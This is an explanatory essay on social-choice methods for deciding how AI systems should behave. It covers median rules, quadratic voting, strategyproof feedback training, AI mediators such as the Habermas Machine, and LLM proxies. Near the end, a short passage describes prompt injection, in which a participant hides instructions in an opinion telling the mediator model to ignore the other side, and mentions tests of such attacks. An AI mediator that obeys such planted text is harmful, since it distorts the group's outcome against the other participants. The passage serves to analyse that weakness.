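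Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes can win and people may have any preferences, the only voting rule under which no one can ever gain by misreporting is a dictatorship, in which one person's favorite always wins. Rules that use chance do little better. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) restates Gibbard's later theorem that such a rule, if it uses chance, must be a lottery over rules that either let one person choose or allow only two outcomes. By the revelation principle, asking people in rounds doesn't avoid these limits.

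The operator can't tell how much people care if they can exaggerate freely. According to *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, it is generally impossible to learn the scale of people's utilities without monetary payments. The operator can still learn whether a person cares more about when the AI refuses requests than about how long its answers are, if having more influence over one means having less over the other.

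### Taking the median

On a question like answer length, preferences are usually single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal length and is less happy the farther the actual length is from it in either direction. The center can then get honest reports by asking for everyone's ideal and adopting the median. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose ideals are 100, 200 and 400 words, the median is 200.

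Ana would like shorter answers, but if she claims an ideal of zero, the median is still 200. If she claims more than 200, the median moves away from her. Chloe, who would like longer answers, can't move the median toward her ideal either, and Ben already has his ideal. The average would be easier to manipulate, because Chloe could raise it from 233 to 300 by claiming an ideal of 600. The operator who kept asking "shorter or longer?" was approaching the median without asking anyone to state an ideal.

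Like that procedure, the median ignores how much people care.

An operator with many settings could take the median of each, which for a yes-or-no rule is the majority's choice. This is strategy-proof if people's wishes for one setting don't depend on the others and every combination of settings is possible. The first condition often fails for rules. Ana, for example, welcomed the rule allowing dose recommendations only together with the rule about asking for the user's age. Suppose Ben wants only the dose rule and Chloe wants neither. If Ana honestly asks for both, the dose rule passes and the age rule fails, which is her worst outcome. She does better by opposing the dose rule, so that neither passes.

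The second condition fails when settings compete for the same resource. Suppose three features share six seconds of computing time. Ana wants three seconds each for the first and second, Ben for the first and third, and Chloe for the second and third. The median for each feature is three seconds, so the medians add up to nine. The center then has to cut the total to six, and in general people can gain by misreporting when the center adjusts their answers to fit a limit.

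### Spending influence points

In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a procedure that records how much people care about one issue relative to another. Tideman and Plassmann describe it in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (2016). The center proposes levels for several shared behaviors and gives everyone the same number of influence points. Each person divides the points among the behaviors and says whether each level should rise or fall. A person who spends *a* points on a behavior moves its level by √*a* small steps. The center adds up everyone's changes, proposes the new levels and asks again, until the changes cancel out.

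Suppose Ana has 100 points. On her own scale, a one-step increase in checking is worth 4 and a one-step increase in citing sources is worth 3. The table compares the square-root rule with a rule that gives one step per point.

| Points on checks and sources | Ana's gain, one step per point | Ana's gain, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 400 | 40.0 |
| 94 and 6 | 394 | 46.1 |
| 64 and 36 | 364 | 50.0 |
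| 50 and 50 | 350 | 49.5 |

With one step per point, Ana spends everything on checks, and the center learns only which behavior she cares about most. Under the square-root rule, the first step costs one point, the second costs three more and the third five more. She therefore stops buying steps on checks when her next point would do as much good on sources. Her best choice is 8 steps on checks and 6 on sources, the same 4-to-3 ratio as her values. In general, she does best by moving behavior k by

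Xₖ = uₖ/(2μ)

steps, where uₖ is what one step is worth to her and μ is what one more point is worth to her. Here μ is 0.25, so she moves checks by 4/0.5, or 8 steps.

This holds for a participant too small to change the level much. If Ana's points could push the number of checks past her ideal, the last steps would be worth less than 4 to her and she would spend less on them. She also has to be myopic, because someone who looked ahead could save points on a behavior that others were about to push in the direction they wanted.

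The points don't measure how much Ana cares compared with Ben. Suppose that, in the same units as Ana's values, each extra step of checks harms Ben by 30 and each extra step of sources benefits him by 40. He moves checks down by 6 steps and sources up by 8. Ana moves checks up by 8, so they rise by 2 overall, although each step harms Ben by 26 more than it benefits Ana. Tideman and Plassmann note that the result will match Samuelson's condition only by chance, because a point is worth different amounts of money to different people.

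Equal points are easier to defend as fair than as efficient. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* scales each person's utility so that additional power is worth the same to everyone. It shows that, in a very large group whose preferences have a simple quadratic form, some outcome gives people equal power and maximizes total utility on that scale. Someone with more at stake on every issue could still object to the scale.

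The square-root rule matters more than the equal budgets. *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) studies a system that gives people equal amounts of artificial money and sets one price per issue. In the worst case, total utility falls short of the best possible by a factor proportional to the number of people.

Quadratic voting applies the same idea to a single yes-or-no decision, but people pay in money. Buying v votes costs v² dollars. Someone who would gain V dollars, and thinks each vote has a probability p of deciding the outcome, does best by buying pV/2 votes. If p is 2%, a person with $100 at stake buys one vote for $1, and a person with $300 at stake buys three for $9. The option worth more in total then gets more votes. This simple argument assumes that p is the same for everyone. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) found that the method approaches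 efficiency as the group grows, even though p varies from person to person.

*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* describes a trial in which users made decisions about AI models by quadratic voting and weighted ranking. On a five-point scale, participants gave an average of 4.14 to the statement that the voting method was a meaningful way to include their voice. This suggests that people will accept such methods, but it doesn't show that they will vote honestly.

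### Moving the proposal a little at a time

Dividing points takes some thought. *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (Garg, Kamble and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler method, in which people adjust the current proposal. The center picks someone at random and lets them move the proposal to the point they like best within a small distance. The next person starts from there. The distance limit shrinks as r, r/2, r/3 and so on, like the steps in the algorithm by Kakhbod and colleagues.

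With one setting, the proposal drifts to the median. Whenever the answer length is above 200 words, Ana and Ben pull it down and only Chloe pulls it up. With several settings, the result depends on how the center measures distance:

| Limit on each person's changes | What Garg and colleagues proved |
|---|---|
| Each setting may move by up to r | Reaches the median of every setting, if people judge settings separately |
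| The squares of the changes may add up to r² | Minimizes the total distance from people's ideals, if each person's loss is the straight-line distance |
| The changes may add up to r | Minimizes total loss, if each person's loss depends only on the setting farthest from their ideal |

The limit on squares is the same constraint as a budget of influence points. For most other preferences, nobody had proved that this version settles. Garg and colleagues showed that if it does settle, then under some conditions it stops where people's preferred directions, weighted equally, cancel out. Under all three limits, the center sets the distance, so it can't learn how much a person cares overall.

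They tested the three versions with 2,000 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Over a week, participants adjusted income tax and federal spending on defense, health care, and a combined category of transportation, science and education. Each version had three groups of about 200 people, and each group worked from two different starting budgets. The center averaged ten responses before updating the proposal.

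With a separate limit for each item, all six runs quickly reached the same budget. That budget nearly matched the median ideals reported by a separate set of people, except on health care. With the limit on squared changes, the groups settled on two different budgets. With the limit on total changes, even a single group could reach different results from its two starting points.

The version that best records relative intensity thus gave inconsistent answers, and the consistent version found medians. The consistent version did pick up a little about intensity, since people far from their ideal used 74% of the allowed movement on the two items they rated most important and 61% on the two they rated least important. It was also less tiring than asking people to state their ideals and weights. That took longer than adjusting two budgets under any of the limits, and many stated ideals were exactly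 where the slider had started.

The experiment tested whether the procedure settles, but it didn't test whether people are honest when the result matters to them. The last person to vote does best by voting honestly, as long as the center doesn't have to correct the result to make it feasible. An earlier voter could try to provoke later ones, but in a large population nobody votes twice and each person has little effect. Groups could still trade votes across settings, a problem Garg and colleagues left for later work.

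### Letting pairs bargain

Sometimes the best compromise is one that nobody has proposed yet. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure in which people look for such compromises in pairs. The center picks two people at random and shows them the current outcome. If they agree on an alternative, it becomes the current outcome for the next pair. Otherwise, the current outcome stays in place. The analysis assumes that each pair reaches the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains over the current outcome.

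Suppose an assistant has on-or-off settings, and a person's loss is the number of settings they consider wrong. The pair then set everything they agree on and leave the rest as it was. If 70% of users want a setting on, a random pair both want it on 49% of the time and both want it off 9% of the time. In the long run, the setting is on with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. On average, 36.2% of users consider the setting wrong, compared with 30% if it were always on, so the loss is 1.207 times the minimum.

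That is close to the worst case. Fain and colleagues proved that the expected loss approaches at most 1.208 times the minimum whenever the options form a median graph, which means that for any three options there is exactly one option that lies between each pair of them. On-or-off settings and points on a line both qualify. Nine rounds with at most 20 people bring the ratio below 1.22, however large the population. A rule that can only choose somebody's ideal can't guarantee a ratio below 2. For more general kinds of distance, bargaining guarantees only that the ratio is at most 3.

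On a median graph, if everyone else honestly states their ideal, nobody gains by misstating their own, even when later rounds are considered. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, which doesn't depend on the others being honest.

With so few participants, the outcome depends on who they happen to be. A setting that 70% of users want on would end up off about 16% of the time. The operator could repeat the process with new people and adopt the most common result. The proof also assumes that people bargain freely from the current outcome. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026) argues that the current outcome can limit what they propose, because changing it takes effort and justification and carries social risk. An operator's first draft might then have more influence than the original guarantee implies.

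### Learning from what people do

An AI system can also infer preferences from behavior. In a multi-principal assistance game, which Fickinger and colleagues introduced in 2020, one AI system serves several people. In the version they analyzed, the system watches each person do some work, estimates what that person values, and acts to maximize the total value for everyone. People can gain by acting as if they cared more about something than they do. For one common learning method, a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration. Fickinger and colleagues point to Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which pranksters taught to make racist remarks in less than a day.

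A collegial mechanism discourages dishonesty by learning people's preferences from work whose results matter to them. Suppose each person takes one action, and the value of any action to them is a whole number from 0 to M. They care β times as much about their own action as about what the AI system does afterward. If they dishonestly choose an action that is worse for them, they lose at least β, and they can gain at most M by changing the system's behavior. So if β is greater than M, honesty is best under any rule. A smaller β also helps. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of preferences for which a person could gain by strategic voting fell from one third to one ninth when their own action mattered as much as the result.

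This could suit an assistant that learns a team's coding style from code the team needs anyway. It is less promising for a refusal policy, because one demonstration affects a user far less than the resulting policy does. As people hand more of their work to AI, their own actions will matter less to them relative to the system's. Demonstrations also tend to show only people's favorites. Suppose Ana values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second option has the highest total value, but neither would demonstrate it.

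### Training on feedback that people can manipulate

Raters who compare answers for a developer usually have no such stake in each choice. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters misreport their preferences to influence the trained model. One of its examples has two raters and two answers. In our reading, Ana values only detail and Ben values only caution. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no caution. If both report honestly, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If Ana pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes detail, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Ana gains a quarter of a unit, and Ben loses half a unit.

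Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can make one existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly. They then used Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to show that a strategy-proof method, in which no rater can gain by lying, can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable total value, where k is the number of raters. This limit holds however much data the method has.

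To see how the loss arises, suppose 100 raters each have a favorite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. A method that follows one rater, even one chosen at random, produces a total value of 1, while the compromise would produce 99.

Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. The developer describes answers by features, such as detail and caution, estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, and takes the median weight for each feature. Since the estimates are uncertain, the developer considers all the medians compatible with the data and chooses the model behavior whose worst case across those medians is best. If every combination of features is possible, the developer can settle each feature separately, so the median discourages lying, as it does for answer length.

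The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Four times as many comparisons halve that limit, provided they cover the full range of behavior the model might learn. The limit on the loss of total value has two parts, which grow in proportion to

√(d/k) and k√(d/n).

Going from 100 raters to 400 halves the first part but quadruples the second. Halving both with 400 raters would require each rater to make 64 times as many comparisons. These are upper limits, so the actual loss may be smaller, but they show why recruiting more people isn't enough on its own.

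The guarantee also relies on the median weight being close to the average. In the college-advice example, the note about financial aid had a large average benefit but annoyed the median student, so adding raters would only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary training on comparisons can become strategy-proof if raters have less to misreport. In the 2025 model, a rater who slightly prefers an answer picks it only a little more than half the time, and can exaggerate by picking it every time. If honest raters always pick the answer they prefer, a rater can lie only about which answer that is. Training then approaches a strategy-proof vote on each issue separately. The developer gets honest answers but loses the information about how strongly raters prefer them, which the variation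 in their choices contained.

### Choosing what to give up

| Rule | When honesty is best | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each setting | Always, if people judge settings separately and all combinations are possible | Information about how much people care |
| Influence points | For small participants who look one round ahead | Comparisons of how much different people have at stake, and assurance that the procedure settles |
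| Local voting with a limit per setting | For the last voter; earlier ones have little effect in a large group | Most information about intensity, and a guarantee against vote trading |
| Bargaining in pairs | When everyone else is honest, on a median graph | A predictable outcome |
| Learning from people's own work | When that work matters much more to them than the system's response | Evidence on questions their work doesn't raise |
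| Median training on comparisons | Almost always, with enough comparisons per rater | A great deal of raters' time, and accuracy when a few people have much more at stake |

An operator can probably accept the median for tone or length, but it is harder to accept for a policy that badly hurts a minority. Suppose an operator uses influence points for ten issues, and most people spread their 100 points evenly, moving each issue by about 3.2 steps. People who spend all their points on one policy move it by 10 steps, so they can block a change that everyone else wants if they make up at least 24% of users. A smaller group would lose no matter how badly the change hurt its members. To protect that group, the operator would have to decide before the first round what the procedure is not allowed to change.

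## Letting a language model write the proposals

The procedures described so far adjust a number or choose among settings listed in advance. But most rules for an AI system are sentences, and the wording that would suit a group best may be one nobody has thought of. An AI mediator, a language model that drafts proposals and revises them after people respond, can search for that wording. The mediator also has far more room to shape the outcome than a planning board, which could only raise or lower a price or quantity.

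### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who studied how people reach mutual understanding by communicating. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of up to five, they considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

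Participants never talk to each other. Each writes a short opinion, and a language model drafts possible group statements from all the opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system holds four of these simulated elections with 16 drafts each, so it considers 64 drafts but people rank only the four winners. Participants then criticize the draft the group ranked highest, the system writes revised drafts, and everyone ranks those too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the winning revision. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

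Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of people acting as mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements, a modest advantage. The machine was also faster, taking seconds rather than minutes. Groups were less divided afterward, whereas Tessler's team found no such change when people only shared their opinions with each other.

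In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers reassess the system and attribute most of its success to the simulated elections. The model that predicts rankings was small and dated, but training on people's actual rankings made it more accurate than a much larger general-purpose model. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the critiques gave minorities more weight than that. The experiments stopped after one round of critiques, although the design allows more.

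### What replaces prices and marginal reports

The current draft corresponds to the current level in the MDP procedure. A critique is the closest thing to a marginal report because it describes a change the critic would welcome, but it doesn't show how much the change is worth to them. If Ana, Ben and Chloe value another check at $4, $3 and $2, the center can add these numbers and compare the total with the cost. But if they call a draft too strict, too vague and too long, their critiques can't be added, so the result depends on how the model combines them.

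The Habermas Machine has no equivalent of a price, so participants can request as many changes as they like without giving anything up. But like Malinvaud's 1967 center and the learning-based auctions, it works from a model of each participant, which it uses to predict how that person would rank its drafts before it asks them.

The Habermas Machine has a much weaker stopping rule than the MDP procedure. The MDP procedure stops when the reports add up to the cost, and until then the gap between the two helps the operator estimate how much is left to gain. The Habermas Machine stops after a fixed number of rounds. The operator can see that people like the latest draft, but not whether a much better one exists.

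### Whether more rounds help

In the Habermas Machine experiments, people approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, even after the researchers controlled for the extra time and effort participants had spent. This supports one round of revision. In the thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tried five rounds, but with simulated participants. Gudiño-Rosero built an AI agent for each of 138 Swiss lawmakers, using their voting records, speeches and other documents from 2003 to 2023. The agents then worked out party statements on 12 proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026.

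In each round, an AI mediator wrote four drafts of at most 200 tokens (words or fragments of words). Every agent described what each draft got right, omitted or distorted, and gave a one-sentence verdict, which the program converted into a rating from 1 to 5. The mediator adopted the draft with the highest average rating and used the feedback on it to write the next four. To measure representation, Gudiño-Rosero sorted each party's lawmakers into factions by their votes and counted a faction as represented if the average rating it gave was at least 3.75. The party's own press release on the same proposal served as the comparison.

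After the fifth round, the mediator's drafts represented clearly more factions than the press release in these cases:

| Party | Proposals on which the mediator did better |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 |

Press releases are a weak baseline, since parties write them partly to project unity. The agents' ratings of press releases also matched ratings based on the lawmakers' later speeches much better for the Social Democrats (a correlation of 0.68) than for the Swiss People's Party (0.22). The counts compare the fifth round with a press release rather than with the first round, so an operator can't tell from them whether representation improved over the rounds, settled early or drifted.

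The rule itself allows drift, because the mediator has to adopt one of the four new drafts even if the agents liked the previous text better than all of them. Keeping the previous text on the ballot would prevent the average rating from falling, as long as people rate the same text the same way in every round. A small faction's rating could still fall while the average rose.

Majority votes offer no such protection. Suppose three people choose among three policies on medication doses. Ana prefers the strict policy, then one that requires the assistant to ask the user's age, then the lenient one. Ben prefers the age question, then the lenient policy, then the strict one. Chloe prefers the lenient policy, then the strict one, then the age question, which she finds intrusive. If the current policy is lenient, Ana and Ben vote to replace it with the age question. Ana and Chloe then vote to switch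 to the strict policy, and Ben and Chloe vote to return to the lenient one, so three majority votes leave the group where it started.

No one has proved that the Habermas Machine or the simulated lawmakers' procedure converges, or that each round improves on the last. Convergence can be proved for a stricter rule, under which the center replaces the current text only if at least one person prefers the new one and nobody prefers the old one. As in the MDP procedure, no round then leaves anyone worse off. Once replaced, a text can't come back, and the number of texts of up to 200 tokens is finite, so the revisions must eventually stop. If the model also always has some chance of drafting an improvement when one exists, they will stop only at a Pareto efficient text.

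These conditions are hard to meet because people would have to answer honestly and keep the same preferences. A single objector could block any change, which makes the rule impractical for large groups. The procedure could also be slow. If each draft has a 1% chance of being an improvement that everyone accepts, a center that writes four drafts per round needs about 25 rounds on average to find one.

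Generating more drafts may help more than adding discussion. Zaghouani cites DeliberationBench, a test in which several language models discussed a question before answering. Generating several answers and picking the best one beat the most successful discussion method by a factor of six, and cost less. The test involved models rather than people, who may learn something from each other's reasons. But the result fits the finding that the Habermas Machine owes most of its success to choosing well among many drafts.

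### Guarantees for texts nobody has written

Chooi and colleagues think the Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, is wrong for finding common ground because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. In the 2024 experiments, minorities had influence on average, but that doesn't protect a minority in any particular group.

One proposed standard is the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group the power to block a share of the possible texts equal to its share of the population. If 30% of people all prefer the same set of texts to some draft, and that set contains more than 70% of the possible texts, the draft fails. Suppose a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and 55% of people like the insulting one best. The Schulze method picks it. The proportional veto core excludes it,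 because the other 45% all prefer the 99 neutral statements, which are more than the required 55% of the drafts.

A simple procedure finds a text that meets the standard. The center collects a list of drafts, picks a person at random, and removes the draft that person likes least. It repeats this with new random picks until one draft is left. To see why this works, suppose the list has 100 drafts, so there are 99 removals, and members of some group are picked for 30 of them. Each of those 30 drafts was removed because of a member who liked it no better than the final draft. That leaves at most 69 drafts that the whole group could prefer to the final one, just short of the number they would need to block it.

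When the population is large and the supply of possible texts is endless, the center can only sample both, so Chooi and colleagues allow a tolerance ε. A group that makes up a fraction s of the population can block a text only if its members all prefer more than 1 − s + ε of the possible texts to it. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, 30 drafts will include an acceptable one with 95% probability. The formula in the proof calls for about 10,800 drafts to identify an acceptable one, and the first people picked would have to find their least favorite among nearly all of them. Under any procedure, the number of drafts and answers needed in the worst case grows with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance quadruples it.

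Ordinary cases seem much easier. Chooi and colleagues simulated 100 people and 100 statements on each of six political topics, and gave each method a random 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. They measured how much tolerance the chosen statement needed to pass. The table shows the averages for the abortion topic, in percentage points, for a politically mixed population and for conservatives only.

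| Method | Mixed population | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that satisfies the proportional veto core for the sample | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Language model that knows only the topic | 1.0 | 27.8 |
| Language model with descriptions of the 20 people | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Random statement | 6.1 | 17.5 |

In the mixed population, the Schulze method needed 1.1 points, about the same as a model that knew nothing about the people. When everyone was conservative, the uninformed model did worse than a random choice. A language model seems to have a general idea of what counts as a compromise, and an operator whose users differ from the general public shouldn't rely on that idea.

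*Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, aims for several statements that together represent a population. Suppose 100 people get five statements, and the center assigns 20 people to each. The assignment fails if some group of 20 would all have been better off with the same alternative statement. For example, they might all rate another possible statement at least 3 out of 4 but rate their assigned statements below 3. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not only those on a list.

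The center uses a language model to predict how a given person would rate a given statement and to find the possible statement that would best satisfy a group of a given size. With groups of 20, the center first requests the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who like it best, and repeats this with the rest. Fish and colleagues proved that this always produces a representative set of statements if the model's answers are perfect.

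The proof, like Nisan and Segal's results on bundles, has a discouraging worst case. If five statements must represent 1,000 people and the model can take in only 125 people's views at a time, guaranteeing representation can take more than 6.9 million requests for statements. But the worst case requires an enormous variety of statements that each appeal to a different set of people. If opinions vary in a limited number of ways, the model can work from random samples of people, and the samples don't have to grow with the population.

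In a trial, 100 Americans described how far they thought chatbots should adapt to their users, and the system wrote five statements. Of 100 new participants, 75 said their assigned statement captured their view perfectly, and 18 said it mostly did. This is a good result, but the operator still has to turn the five statements into a plan. They could serve as five default settings for users to choose from, but if a refusal policy has to be the same for everyone, the operator would still have to pick one.

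Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build the text one token at a time. (MDP here means Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choices, not the planning procedure.) For each person, they give a language model that person's opinion and treat the probability it assigns to each possible next token as the person's support for that token. If the center may choose the final text by lottery, it can pick the lottery that maximizes the product of everyone's expected support. Blair and Larson use a known theorem to show that no group can do better by taking its share of the probability and assigning it to other texts. For example, 30% of people could not all gain by exchanging the lottery for a 30% chance of a text they prefer.

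They have no such guarantee for a single text. There, their program keeps the four most promising partial texts at each step, scoring each by the person whose model rates it lowest. On three questions from the Habermas Machine data, the lowest-rating model gave the finished text's tokens an average probability of about 35%, compared with 6% for the Habermas Machine's statement. But the program searched for texts that score well on this measure, and a different model wrote the Habermas Machine's statement. The probabilities also matched people's ratings only weakly, so the comparison doesn't show that people would like the new texts better.

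| System | What people answer | When it stops | What theorists proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP procedure | Marginal values | When the values add up to the cost | Convergence to an efficient plan without losses along the way, given honesty and convex preferences |
| Habermas Machine | Opinions, rankings and critiques | After one round of critiques | Nothing |
| Simulated lawmakers | Feedback and a verdict on each draft | After five rounds | Nothing |
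| Removing drafts | Which draft they like least | When one draft is left | The survivor is probably close to the proportional veto core |
| Generative social choice | Opinions and a few sample ratings | After a set number of statements | Proportional representation, if the model answers perfectly |
| Token by token | Opinions | At the end of the text | Fairness of the lottery, but not of a single text |

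The proofs for text cover only choosing from a supply of drafts or building a text once. Systems that revise a text in response to critiques are supported only by experiments.

### How the center can steer

Participants can only choose among the drafts they see. Blair and Larson argue that a model asked to write a fair statement gains a new kind of control over the agenda, because nobody can observe which trade-offs it made or which parts of people's opinions it emphasized.

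A provably fair voting rule doesn't remove this control. Suppose 30% of users oppose any policy that lets an assistant recommend medication doses, and the other 70% want one. The center writes 100 drafts, and users remove them one at a time until one is left, with opponents making 30 of the 99 removals. If 25 drafts allow dose recommendations, the opponents can remove all 25, and the final policy won't allow dose recommendations. With the same users and rule, if the operator's instructions lead the model to write 80 such drafts, the opponents run out of removals and the final policy will allow dose recommendations. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the drafts has to be broadly acceptable, and suggest having the model write each draft from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen participant. About 30% of the drafts would then reflect an opponent's viewpoint.

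The center can also steer the outcome by choosing when to stop. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe's majority votes, an operator who wanted the strict policy could end the process as soon as that policy won a vote. A system that predicts everyone's ranking could work out a sequence of proposals that leads to the operator's preferred policy before the first vote. An operator who wants to be trusted should therefore announce the number of rounds in advance and let outsiders check the instructions that produce the drafts.

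Even an honest center may depend heavily on its first draft. The Habermas Machine is given the first winning statement when it writes revisions, and people critique what that statement covers, so an issue it leaves out may never come up. Building a text token by token has a similar problem. Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, describes several models voting on each token, one of them instructed to add emojis. If that model loses the first few hundred votes, it may continue in the style of the text so far and stop voting for emojis. Voting on whole sentences would keep minority passages intact, but two models would rarely propose the same sentence, so it would be harder to discover where they agree.

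An operator can test whether the result depends on the starting draft by running the process from several different drafts, as Garg and colleagues did with budgets. If the final texts lead to the same behavior, the starting point probably doesn't matter much. Otherwise, the operator has been influencing the result through its choice of draft without noticing.

### Vague agreement and strategic critiques

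When the MDP procedure settles on three checks, everyone understands the result the same way, but people can agree on a sentence because they interpret it differently. Suppose a draft says that the assistant should handle medication questions carefully while respecting adults' right to information. Ana, who wants it to refuse such questions, and Ben, who wants it to state doses, might both endorse this. The operator would then have high approval ratings but still not know how the assistant should handle medication questions.

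Tessler and colleagues worry that a system seeking approval from very large groups would write short, bland statements. In Fish and colleagues' study of 100 participants, the model's statements tended to be "milquetoast" when it worked from everyone's views at once, but it did better with small groups of like-minded people. Its drafts also changed with the wording of the instructions and the order in which it received people's views, so the operator may need to generate several and compare them.

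Tessler and colleagues suggest building a group statement in stages. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement, then ten clusters of tables, and finally one group. People could check their own table's statement, which they can't do for a summary of a thousand opinions. But each merger could lose more detail. When Gudiño-Rosero drafted statements for factions and then combined them, representation improved for the Greens and The Centre but worsened for the other parties in the comparison. Gudiño-Rosero also notes that a merged text can satisfy every faction while hiding their disagreements from voters.

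A simple test is to ask people what the draft would require in specific cases, such as when an adult asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller. If 95% endorse the draft but split evenly on what the assistant should do, the draft has not settled the question. Specific cases also make it clearer what to revise in the next round.

The other weakness is that people may not write what they think. Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input, and that repeated use might teach people how to manipulate it. Because revised statements gave minorities extra weight, someone could gain by posing as a dissenter or objecting to a draft they would have accepted. Combining rankings instead of ratings prevents people from gaining influence by exaggerating how much they dislike a draft. But Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies to the vote, so people can sometimes gain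 by misreporting their rankings.

People can also gain by removing drafts strategically. Suppose three drafts remain, and Ana removes one before Ben removes another. Both like the third draft least, but Ana likes the first best and Ben likes the second best. If Ana honestly removes the third draft, Ben removes the first, and the second wins. If she removes the second instead, Ben removes the third, and the first, her favorite, wins.

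Language models add a form of manipulation that has no equivalent in the planning literature. In a prompt injection, a participant hides instructions to the model inside an opinion or critique, such as telling it to ignore the other side. Gudiño-Rosero tested how the balance of opinions and the style of the attack affect the success of such injections, using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom. Screening the text for hidden instructions can help, but it won't detect a well-written exaggeration.

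### Whether agreement is the right aim

Some critics object to the goal itself. As Zaghouani summarizes the debate, Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves, and that Habermas never treated consensus as a goal to steer deliberation toward. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimize, what to train on and how to combine opinions already involves a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that such systems can take the politics out of political questions by treating them as technical ones. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, accepts that the 2024 results are statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. The Habermas Machine leaves little room for such relationships because its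 participants never meet.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can be a list of what the group agrees and disagrees about, which people then use to negotiate or vote. It need not mean shared conviction. They also treat the machine's statements as proposals that people may reject, not as binding policies. This answers the charge that the system forces people to agree, but *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes training the original machine for a narrower goal, which was to maximize the group's approval ratings. A statement that spells out a painful disagreement may well get lower ratings than one that avoids it.

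Zaghouani proposes that every draft name the conflicts it leaves unresolved and link each clause to the contributions behind it. To check a link, the system would rewrite the clause without that contribution and see what changes. Participants could challenge three clauses per round, those from small groups could challenge more, and no text would take effect until people approved it. These proposals still need testing, and the links could be wrong, but the changes would make it harder for a center to hide what it left out.

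Planning theory offers a different reply to the critics, because its procedures don't aim at consensus. Ana, Ben and Chloe settled on three checks though they still valued checks differently, and the payments made the plan acceptable to each of them. An AI mediator could play a more limited part in such a procedure by turning a vague dispute about medical advice into a few concrete policies and stating clearly how they differ. People could then choose among the policies by voting, dividing influence points or giving a round of marginal reports.

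## Letting an AI answer for each person

Many planning procedures need dozens of rounds, and most people will complete only a few. An AI proxy answering for each person could remove this limit. Ana might spend ten minutes telling a proxy what she wants from an assistant, and the proxy could then answer 300 questions about checks, sources and refusals without her. The center could take smaller steps and ask about more combinations of rules. But each answer would be a guess about Ana, and asking the proxy more questions would add no information about her beyond what she told it.

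### How much effort proxies save

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tested proxies in simulated auctions with three bidders and six items, such as tablets and headphones. The auctioneer repeatedly proposes an allocation with prices, and each proxy answers whether its bidder would accept. To answer, a conventional proxy asks its bidder which bundle they would want at those prices and what it is worth to them. Auctions with these proxies reached 75% of the highest possible total value after about ten exchanges with each bidder. Language-model proxies that also guessed the value of other bundles needed four exchanges, and those that began with an open question needed two.

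A language model that only chose which questions to ask did about as well as the conventional proxy, so the saving came from the guesses. A hybrid proxy switches to the conventional method after ten rounds and gradually reduces its guesses to zero, to ensure the auction still ends with the best allocation. Real people's preferences may be harder to guess, because GPT-4o mini simulated all 27 bidders and also acted as their proxies.

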